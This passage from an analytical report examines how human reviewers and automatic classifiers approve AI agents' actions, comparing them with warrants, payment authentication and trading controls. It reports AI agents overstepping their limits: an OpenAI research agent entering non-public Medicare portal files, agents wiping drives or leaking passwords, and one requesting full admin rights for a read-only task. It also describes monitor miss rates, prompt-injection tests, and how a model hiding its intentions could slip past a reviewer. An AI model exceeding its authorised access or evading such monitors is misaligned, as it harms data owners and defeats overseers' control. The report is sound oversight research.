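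Anchoring means that people who see a proposed answer before forming their own view tend to end up close to it. An agent's application always contains a proposed answer. One remedy is to show the reviewer the evidence first and have them record a judgment before they see the proposed action. For the hospital's server, a reviewer might read the network alerts and write down what they would do before learning that the agent proposes to disconnect the machine. This would take longer, so it is more realistic for the mailbox than for the server.

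People who stop doing a job also lose track of what is happening in it and eventually lose some of their skill. This may be the hardest problem for an external authoriser, who has never run the hospital's network and sees only isolated requests from it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also recommend that supervisors not benefit from the output they approve, which is close to the legal requirement that a magistrate be neutral. Such independence removes a motive for approving requests, but it doesn't address the other problems, such as losing track of the work and losing skill.

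An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows where programmers' checks of an agent's code fail. Each of the 36 participants did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. For instance, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

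Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, though they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65. In 23 cases this checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five cases they had that evidence but did not recognize what it meant. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at four or five out of five.

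So a log showing that a reviewer opened the records and ran a query is weak evidence that they understood the request. The time they spent is slightly better evidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how long people stay alert after seeing an agent fail. When the hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one successful task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may be partly chance. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has just caught a dangerous request would be more alert for the next one but would soon return to normal.

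*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises baggage-screening research showing that people find a smaller share of targets when these appear in 2% of images than when they appear in 50%. When targets are rare, people also decide more quickly that nothing is there. Most experiments on agents have used mixtures much closer to 50%, so they overstate how well reviewers would do when the actions they should reject are rare.

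Requiring authorisers to write reasons may not reveal much about whether they are paying attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of people reviewing code with AI, found signs of habituation in what reviewers approved, but the wording of their comments did not deteriorate as expected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers may also deceive reviewers or deliberately tire them.

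### Planted test requests

Planting faults is the remaining way to test whether reviewers are really checking, since neither their activity nor their written comments show this reliably. Airports have done this for years. Their software projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real luggage, records whether the screener notices, and gives feedback. Many countries require it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

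*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. People can evidently stay alert for rare dangers when their training, feedback and continued employment all depend on it. However, recognising a gun in a picture is a narrower skill than judging whether a mailbox search is justified, so an authoriser for agents might not score as high.

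*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar tests for bank staff who approve an agent's actions. Under its draft standard, a bank could not say its agent works under human approval merely because someone had to click a button. If the logs showed that staff approved actions reflexively, the standard would classify the agent as one that handles whole tasks by itself and asks for help only when needed.

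The office can measure a reviewer's catch rate with planted bad requests, then use the reviewer's refusal rate on real requests to estimate how many bad ones get through. Suppose a reviewer catches half the planted faults and refuses 2% of real requests. If the real faults are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, and the reviewer refuses no sound requests, then about 4% of real requests are bad and half of those get through.

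Estimating how often a reviewer catches faults takes a fair number of tests. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted faults has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If the reviewer catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to 83% to 94%. Someone who decides only a few requests a week would take years to see a hundred tests, so a small office would have to pool its reviewers' results.

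Realism is harder to achieve. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If reviewers learn to recognise the tests, their scores will overstate how well they catch real threats. Reviewers could spot a planted agent request if it referred to an employee who does not exist or a server that nobody has mentioned before. The safest test is probably a real past request with one material fact changed.

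Testing reviewers with planted faults also changes the job being measured. If one real request in a thousand is harmful and the host adds a planted fault for every fifty requests, the reviewer sees faults about twenty times as often. That should make the reviewer more alert, which is one reason airports run such tests. But the measured catch rate holds only while the tests continue, and an office that cut them to save time would no longer know how well its reviewers worked.

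Feedback may also help. In the programming experiment, participants learned after three tasks how well their solutions had worked, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. Practice could explain some of this improvement. Their confidence in wrong answers hardly changed.

A reviewer could score perfectly by refusing everything, so the office must also measure wrong refusals. It could have people re-examine past cases without time pressure, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests. Experts will not always agree on the right answer because, as Turan (2026) observes in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, whether an action is risky depends on context and on how much risk someone will tolerate.

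Mitchell and colleagues support planted errors but point out that they are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working for the score. If the hospital wrote the tests for an external authoriser's reviewers and published the results, it could also use them to discredit a reviewer who refused too often. The tests should come from a body that neither applies for permissions nor grants them.

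### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested anything close to a warrant for agents, in which trained, independent reviewers read the written grounds for each request and few requests are harmful. Such a study would not be especially difficult to run.

A university or regulator could hire 200 people with relevant experience, such as hospital IT staff, court clerks and the officials who already approve communications data requests. They would train for a week and pass a test before starting. The researchers would run agents in a simulated hospital network with invented patients and employees, collect the agents' requests, and alter some to make them harmful. Some would be obviously harmful, such as a command to wipe a working server. In others, the agent would ask for access to more mailboxes than the complaint justified, leave out the record that explained an alert,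 or complete a forbidden transfer begun several steps earlier. A panel with unlimited time would decide the correct answers beforehand and set aside any request it could not agree on.

The reviewers would work six hours a day for 20 days, in five groups of 40. The planned workloads range from unhurried reading to about the pace of the approval-screen experiment. The middle workload is close to the median time for approvals in Utah, two minutes and fifty seconds.

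| Reviewer's position | Requests per day | Time for each | Share harmful | Harmful requests the group would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30 | 12 minutes | 1% | 240 |
| Independent | 120 | 3 minutes | 1% | 960 |
| Independent | 720 | 30 seconds | 1% | 5,760 |
| Independent | 120 | 3 minutes | 10% | 9,600 |
| Employed by the hospital, with a bonus for finished tasks | 120 | 3 minutes | 1% | 960 |

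The first three groups differ only in workload. Comparing the second group with the fourth would show the effect of rarity, and comparing it with the fifth would show the effect of independence. On a random half of the days, reviewers would see only the command and a short description. On the other days, they would see a full application with the agent's written grounds, the original instruction and the underlying records. This would test whether written grounds improve decisions or just make approval feel more thorough.

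The researchers would record harmful requests caught, wrong refusals, review time and the total delay, including time in the queue. They would also check whether performance fell over the day and the month, and put every request through an automatic approver. The important figure from that comparison is how many harmful requests the people caught but the software allowed, which was 6 out of 116 in Anthropic's study.

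Even 1% may be much higher than the real rate of harm. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the group with twelve minutes per request would expect to see two or three harmful requests in the month, too few to measure performance. The researchers would have to estimate performance at that rate from the difference between the 1% and 10% groups, which is weak evidence.

The 200 reviewers would work 4,000 days in total, roughly what the Dutch review board's 17 staff work in a year. If the group with twelve minutes caught nearly everything and the group with thirty seconds caught little, the procedure's success would depend mainly on how many reviewers a country would pay for. If even the group with twelve minutes missed most of the subtle cases, hiring more reviewers would not help.

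## Approval in AI agents already in use

Coding agents have millions of users, many of whom approve or refuse an agent's actions every working day. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which both make coding agents, published some counts of these decisions while explaining why they had built automatic approvers to take over most of them.

### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which it published in March. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless, just as a high approval rate does not prove that judges are. But when Claude Code writes a plan and asks the user to approve it before starting, users reject it 39% of the time.

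Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python. The second rule is hardly narrower, because the agent can write any program and then run it. Nearly everyone with a standing permission had one this broad if these are percentages of all active users, but only about half did if they are percentages of the users who had written one.

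A rule such as "allow Python" has the same defect as Lord Halifax's warrant, because it specifies a means and lets whoever holds the permission choose the act.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% approval rate therefore excludes the many prompts that users had turned off. Refusals fell from 7% to 3% between the two accounts, although the remaining prompts might be expected to involve more doubtful actions and be refused more often. The agent may have improved, or people may have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic updated its August announcement in October but did not change the usage figures.

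Earlier Anthropic research, from February 2026, is more encouraging. It found that experienced users let the agent approve more of its own actions but also interrupted it more often. They had apparently moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in, which resembles the Dutch supervision of hacking operations. This kind of supervision helps only with actions that someone can stop halfway.

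### Approving a plan instead of each action

The gap between 3% and 39% seems to be a reason to ask people about plans, which they evidently read and challenge. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work, but sees each plan once, in ordinary language, before anything has happened.

However, rejecting a plan is different from refusing a command, and many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. According to *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the product, the user can approve the plan and leave the steps to the automatic approver, approve it and check each edit by hand, or tell the agent to keep planning. Someone who wants a different design or one more test will choose the last option. To find out how many dangerous plans people stop, researchers would have to plant some.

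Approving a plan also doesn't settle who makes the agent follow it. In Claude Code, approval switches the session into another mode, and the user or the automatic approver must then notice any command that departs from the plan. Unless the host turns the plan into a scoped permission, the plan is closer to a statement of purpose than to a warrant. Suppose the hospital's security manager approves a plan to "find out who leaked the records". The agent might reasonably read that as covering every mailbox in the building. If the host instead limited the agent's permission to one mailbox and one month, the limit would hold even when nobody was watching.

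### How Claude Code's automatic approver works

Anthropic calls its automatic approver auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. According to a later edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is the starting mode for interactive sessions generally, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor, from Claude Code version 2.1.283.

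When the agent proposes an action, the host first compares it with fixed lists. Reading and searching go ahead without review, as do edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can normally reverse. Narrow standing permissions still apply, but the host ignores broad ones such as "allow Python". Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and most other actions then go to a second model, the classifier.

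The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the text that the agent's tools return, because an attacker might have hidden instructions there. A warrant application, by contrast, consists largely of the applicant's reasons. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching an agent that exceeded its instructions. People in the approval-screen experiment did better with more context, but they saw an accurate record, whereas an agent's account of its own conduct may be closer to advocacy.

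Review has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a single yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the classifier flags an action, it processes the same material again and reasons before deciding.

The rules cover four kinds of harm: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or credentials, and bypassing review on systems that other people share. Later versions block more actions, such as merging code that no person has approved or printing a live password into a file. A user can lift most of these blocks with a specific request, but not with a vague one. "Clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise deleting branches from a shared server. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination falls under a "hard deny", which the classifier should never approve. To do that,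 a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. Three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, return control to the user. If no user is present, the host ends the run. This is a cruder limit on repeated applications than the British rule that police must bring additional grounds when they reapply.

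One concern with using auto mode in place of warrants is that it can lose a limit the user has set. The classifier enforces limits stated in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed it", but it rereads them from the transcript each time. In a long session, the host may shorten the transcript and drop the message that set the limit. Anthropic advises writing a fixed rule when a limit must hold.

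Auto mode is also much stricter about damage and leaks than about reading files. The agent's file-reading tools run without a prompt, except the first time they reach outside the working folders. If the hospital's personnel files were on the same machine, the agent might read them without the classifier checking whether it should. An administrator can block reading outside the working folders, but would have to anticipate the need.

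### How often the approver is wrong

| Test of Anthropic's approver | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, March | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions, March | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, March | Allowed the attempt | 5.7% |
| Invented attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, August | Allowed the attack | 7%, down from 12% before changes |

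These figures do not form a trend, because each test used different material. Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real work. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the later experiment with professional testers, the approver missed 11% of the planted commands.

If 10,000 actions reached the approver and ten of them were dangerous, then at the March rates the approver would stop about eight of the ten, let two through and block 40 harmless actions. Most of its refusals would be mistakes, which is tolerable only because the agent can usually find another way to continue.

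The 17% miss rate was partly the result of a choice to reduce wrong refusals. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the actions that exceeded instructions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage removed nearly all the wrong refusals but let more of the dangerous actions through. A hospital that cared more about the misses could send everything the first stage flagged to a person. In the staff sample, that would mean reviewing about 850 harmless requests for every 10,000 actions, the workload that produced approval fatigue in the first place.

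In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A magistrate would recognise this as a question of how far a permission extends. Anthropic had not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixed the problem without unacceptable drawbacks.

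The company also describes some of the approver's successes. In one session, an agent asked to set up read-only billing access chose a role with full administrative control, and the approver noticed the mismatch. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs in progress. These examples show what the approver can catch, but a company will naturally choose favorable examples to describe.

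### Comparing harm under manual and automatic approval

The August account also compares harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage to live systems, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity the company tested.

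Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, and some choose by risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent touches production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions would contain more of the work in which a mistake can reach severity 7, and so would show more serious harm even if both kinds of approval worked equally well.

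The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. Suppose each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions out of 10,000. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the harm was identical. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

Other differences favour auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code runs nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so an automatic session may include many more actions and more chances to cause harm. Some "manual" sessions may also have had broad standing permissions, in which case nobody reviewed much of what happened.

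The result is reasonable evidence that auto mode is no worse than what typical users do. It is much weaker evidence about how auto mode compares with a reviewer who reads every request, and Anthropic still tells users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The company could settle much of the question by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and counting harm in all their sessions.

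### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic approver that OpenAI released in April to answer these requests.

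In an example of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person had to answer three requests instead of 720.

The sandbox removed far more requests than the reviewer did, because it made about 93% of the actions safe enough to need no decision. Claude Code's sandbox similarly reduced permission prompts by 84%, InfoQ (2026) reported. Planners of a warrant office for agents should therefore decide what the agents can reach before estimating how many officers to hire.

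In tests on invented cases, OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. It missed 0.7% of attacks through hidden instructions. That rate rose to 9.8% when the test included destructive deletion and data tampering, though many of the extra misses were arguably too minor to block. People trying to break the system also found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer would not protect against a model that strategically hid its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

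According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its tools, neither of which Anthropic's classifier sees, and it can look up missing facts. It stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer then considers the action again and can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. The user's approval is narrower than most standing permissions and closer to a warrant.

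A test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs does not show which design is better, because auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop. The testers tried 72 attacks through hidden instructions ten times each. With no approver, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while Auto-review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.83%. OpenAI changed its reviewer soon after the test.

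### Approval levels on other platforms

Other companies also sort actions by risk. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, had three levels. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user for a yes or no, or hand control back so that a person can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool.

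Most permission prompts offer only "allow" or "refuse", so a person who wants most of what an agent proposes will probably allow all of it. A reviewer who can edit the request, as a magistrate can narrow a warrant, can approve part of it instead of refusing it outright.

Microsoft told the American standards agency NIST that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. That would reduce the number of requests, but oversight would depend heavily on how the software rates impact and uncertainty. On all these platforms, the user or someone else on the user's side answers the requests, so none of the levels adds an outsider.

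### What 290 reports of damaged files show

The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* date from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158, an agent caused confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or leaking a password. The others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, which implies that six reports involved both problems. The reports are a poor guide to how much prompts help, because people seldom post about a deletion that a prompt let them refuse.

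Host failures were even more common and contributed to 218 reports. In 77 of these, the host controlled its built-in tools but let the agent achieve the same effect through the shell. An agent that could not read or delete a file with the built-in tool used a shell command instead.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Review after the fact would have come too late for much of it. The study proposes keeping all file changes in a temporary layer until the user has seen them together and accepted them. Agents using this system noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary layer, where a user could still reject them.

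An advantage of a final review like this over approving a plan is that the reviewer sees what the agent did, not just what it planned to do. But the review cannot protect secrets the agent has already read, so the system requires approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, apply the idea to single commands. In their example, a routine command to clear out old build files deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. Their system runs the command in an isolated copy and records what it changed or tried to contact. A model then uses that record to decide whether to keep the result, and the agent sees nothing until the model has decided.

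On 682 tasks, this approach ended in harm 6.7% of the time, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. When a harmless-looking tool hid the danger, the rate was 7.8% for this approach and 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. The approach wrongly blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. Wu and colleagues were testing their own system, partly on tasks they had built. One of the six existing systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the results do not measure Anthropic's product.

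An outside officer could also use such a record, which would replace the agent's prediction with an observation. The officer could read it without understanding the command. However, the isolated copy has no outgoing network connection, because nobody can roll back a message that has reached another computer.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that the agent had reached public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls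 OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, added that three other government systems might have been compromised.

The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Anyone asked to approve that task, or a plan to gather Medicare statistics, would have had no reason to object. OpenAI requires approval for unfamiliar domains when its own staff use Codex, but this would probably not have helped either, because an official statistics site is an obvious place to look for health data.

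For prior approval to work, the reviewer would have had to notice the agent moving from the public files to the non-public ones. That would have required knowing which files Services Australia meant to publish and seeing the agent's requests in enough detail to tell the two apart. If those requests looked like ordinary web traffic, a tired user clicking through prompts would almost certainly have missed the move.

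A narrower permission might have worked better. It could have covered only published tables and required the agent to stop and ask whenever a site demanded a login or refused a request. A host can easily detect these refusals, and they should be rare enough for a person to consider each one. But the rule would fail if a site left confidential files unprotected, because the site wouldn't refuse the agent's request.

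Health research can usually wait a few days, so the agent's operator had time to ask Services Australia for access. The agency would have been the natural authoriser because the files belonged to it. Neither the person who set the task nor the company running the model had much reason to represent the agency's interests.

After-the-fact review was also slow. The agency didn't hear from OpenAI for twelve weeks, and emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show further delays and worries within the government. American law allows a similar delay, 90 days, before the target of a wiretap must be told, but a judge has already approved the wiretap.

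### Is the maker's approver an outsider?

If the hospital used auto mode, it could argue that an external authoriser was already checking its agent. Anthropic is a separate company with no interest in whether the hospital closes a particular complaint, and a disaster would damage Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic also writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, which the hospital cannot edit. The classifier never reads the agent's arguments, so in one respect it is harder to influence than a magistrate who hears only the police.

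Trębacz and colleagues make a related case for giving the jobs of acting and approving to separate pieces of software. An agent that has learned to finish tasks may treat approval as an obstacle, whereas a reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. Justice Jackson reasoned the same way about the officer and the magistrate.

The case for calling it internal approval is stronger. The hospital can add exceptions, change what the classifier trusts, or switch it off, and no police force can do that to a judge. More importantly, the classifier mostly checks whether the user authorised the action. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction to make the call was in the user's own message. That may be the right behaviour for a programmer's assistant, but it would not protect an employee whose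 mailbox the hospital wants to read, because the hospital is the user.

Anthropic also has an interest in its classifier approving actions. It promotes auto mode partly as a way to get more work done, and where customers pay by usage, each approval allows more paid work. The Georgia justice who was paid only for the warrants he issued had a cruder version of the same conflict of interest. Since August, Anthropic has not charged most subscribers for the classifier's computing costs, which gives it a reason to keep the checks cheap. If the same company trained both models, the same mistake about what counts as harmless could affect both.

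Outsiders can at least inspect OpenAI's reviewer, since its code and default policy are public. Anthropic has not released the source of auto mode, so *Ajar* had to test it from inside the product. Openness makes an approver easier to check, but not independent. Businesses can also replace part of OpenAI's policy with their own.

A maker's approver is therefore best seen as internal approval, like the police inspector who stops weak applications before they reach the court. There is little reason to call it external when the maker also runs the agent, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. To come closer to an external authoriser, the approver would need rules set by someone other than the maker and the customer, and neither could be allowed to switch it off for high-impact actions. It could also run on another company's model, as when Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's approver on an OpenAI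 model. Under the ruling on the French piracy scheme, serious intrusions by public authorities in the EU would still need a human reviewer.

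## Automatic authorisation in payments, share trading and software permissions

When a customer pays by card, the shop asks the customer's bank to approve the payment, and the bank usually answers within seconds. The shop cannot switch off this check or tell the bank what to decide. American brokers run similar checks on share orders, and software engineers are adapting the method to AI agents. People review hardly any of these requests. Whether a hospital's agent could be controlled in the same way depends on how closely its actions resemble a purchase.

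### One purchase, from the shop to the bank and back

Suppose a customer taps a card to buy a €40 pair of shoes. The shop's terminal sends a message with the card's details, the amount, the shop's identity and a code that the card's chip generates for this purchase. The shop's payment company passes the message to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards it to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software checks that the card is active, that the account has enough money or credit, and that the purchase does not look fraudulent. It then sends its answer back along the same route. If the bank approves, it sets the €40 aside, and the money moves later.

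The fraud check takes very little of this time. Mastercard (2024) announced software that improves a purchase's risk score in under 50 milliseconds. AIToolly's *Mastercard's DI Pro* says the whole trip typically takes under 300 milliseconds, but it is an automated news summary and so a weak source. The volume of transactions is better documented. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records 257.5 billion transactions in the year to September 2025, or about 8,200 a second. At that rate, the number of transactions Visa's networks process in 37 seconds equals the number of requests the British communications data office decides in a year. Visa's volume has since grown to 72 billion transactions in one quarter, according to its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

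The bank is independent of the shop but has a stake in the result. It usually earns a fee on each purchase it approves, like the Georgia justice who was paid only for granting warrants. Unlike him, it often bears the loss when it approves a fraud, and it annoys its customers when it refuses honest purchases, so it has reason to avoid both mistakes. A public office that approved agents' actions would not directly suffer either consequence, and would need some other reason to avoid these mistakes.

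A bank can also let another company apply its policy. Mastercard offers a service that responds to payment requests on the bank's behalf, or reviews and changes the bank's decision before the shop receives it. A small authoriser for agents could likewise write the rules and have a larger organisation apply them.

### When the customer must confirm

Because the bank's approval does not show that the customer wanted to pay, European law requires "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) or a physical trait (such as a fingerprint).

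The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, sets out the detailed rules. When someone pays online, the bank must make the amount and the recipient clear to them. Their confirmation produces a single-use code tied to that amount and recipient, and changing either invalidates it, so software enforces particularity. The payer has to check only two facts, both of which they understand, whereas many permission prompts show a command whose effects the user would have to work out.

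Confirming every payment this way would be tedious, so the regulation lets banks skip the step for small ones. A counter limits how often they can skip it.

| Type of payment | Most the customer can pay without confirming | Limit since the last confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |
| Online | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |

The bank can limit either the total value or the number of payments. Without a counter, a thief could empty an account €30 at a time. An agent poses the same problem when its individually trivial steps add up to harm, and a counter is a much simpler remedy than asking a reviewer to recognise the pattern.

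Customers can also approve some payments in advance. They confirm when they add someone to a list of trusted recipients or set up a series of equal payments to the same recipient, and the bank need not ask again for each payment. The bank also need not ask for confirmation when customers pay fares or parking fees at unattended machines.

Larger online payments can go through without confirmation if the bank's software rates them as low-risk and the payment company's measured fraud rate is low enough. The software must look for signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or an abnormal location. The fraud rate also determines how large an exempt payment may be.

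| Largest exempt payment | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type over 90 days. It includes payments that customers confirmed and fraud losses that the company later recovered. At a rate of 0.13%, €1.30 of every €1,000 paid is fraudulent. A company that wants to exempt card payments of up to €500 has to keep fraud down to €0.10 per €1,000.

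If the rate rises above the limit, the company must tell its regulator at once. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it loses the exemption for payments in that range and can use it again only after a quarter at or below the limit. Auditors check the figures every year. An external auditor must do so in the first year and at least every three years after that.

An agent's operator could earn more freedom in the same way, by showing a low rate of harmful actions. However, the payment formula weights fraud by money, so a company cannot hide a €400 theft behind hundreds of five-cent purchases. If the agent's rate only counted actions, the agent could lower it by performing many harmless ones, such as listing folders. The regulator would have to weight actions by their possible harm, and no unit for that is as convenient as the euro.

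The EU is replacing this law but had not finished by early November 2026. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reported that the member states adopted their position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 and that the European Parliament still had to vote. The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps customer confirmation and still ties it to one amount and one recipient. It leaves new limits for small payments and fraud rates to the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, which must draft them within a year of the law taking effect. The figures in the two tables therefore still apply.

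A more important change would make the customer's bank liable for missing checks. The sending and receiving banks would both have to run fraud monitoring before the money reached the recipient. If the customer's bank could not show that both had done so, it would have to refund the customer, unless the customer had acted fraudulently. A similar rule for agents would make the hospital liable whenever it could not show that someone had checked an action, even if the action was justified. A missing check is easier to prove than a bad decision, but the rule might encourage the hospital to keep thorough records even when its checks were poor.

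### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Traders' software usually reaches an American stock exchange through a broker. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires the broker to put automatic controls between the software and the exchange. These must stop orders with an implausible price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

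A broker is an outside authoriser for a hedge fund's orders, but it is checking itself when the orders come from its own software. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, was responsible for checking its own software's orders.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight had installed new code on its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched this function on. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the function when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server that morning, they switched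 on the old function, which kept sending small orders to the market even after the customers' orders were complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had unintentionally sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

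The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit. On average, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have triggered almost immediately. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Staff had to spot problems on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but could not quickly find the cause. While looking for it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

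Knight also had a warning before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails naming the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

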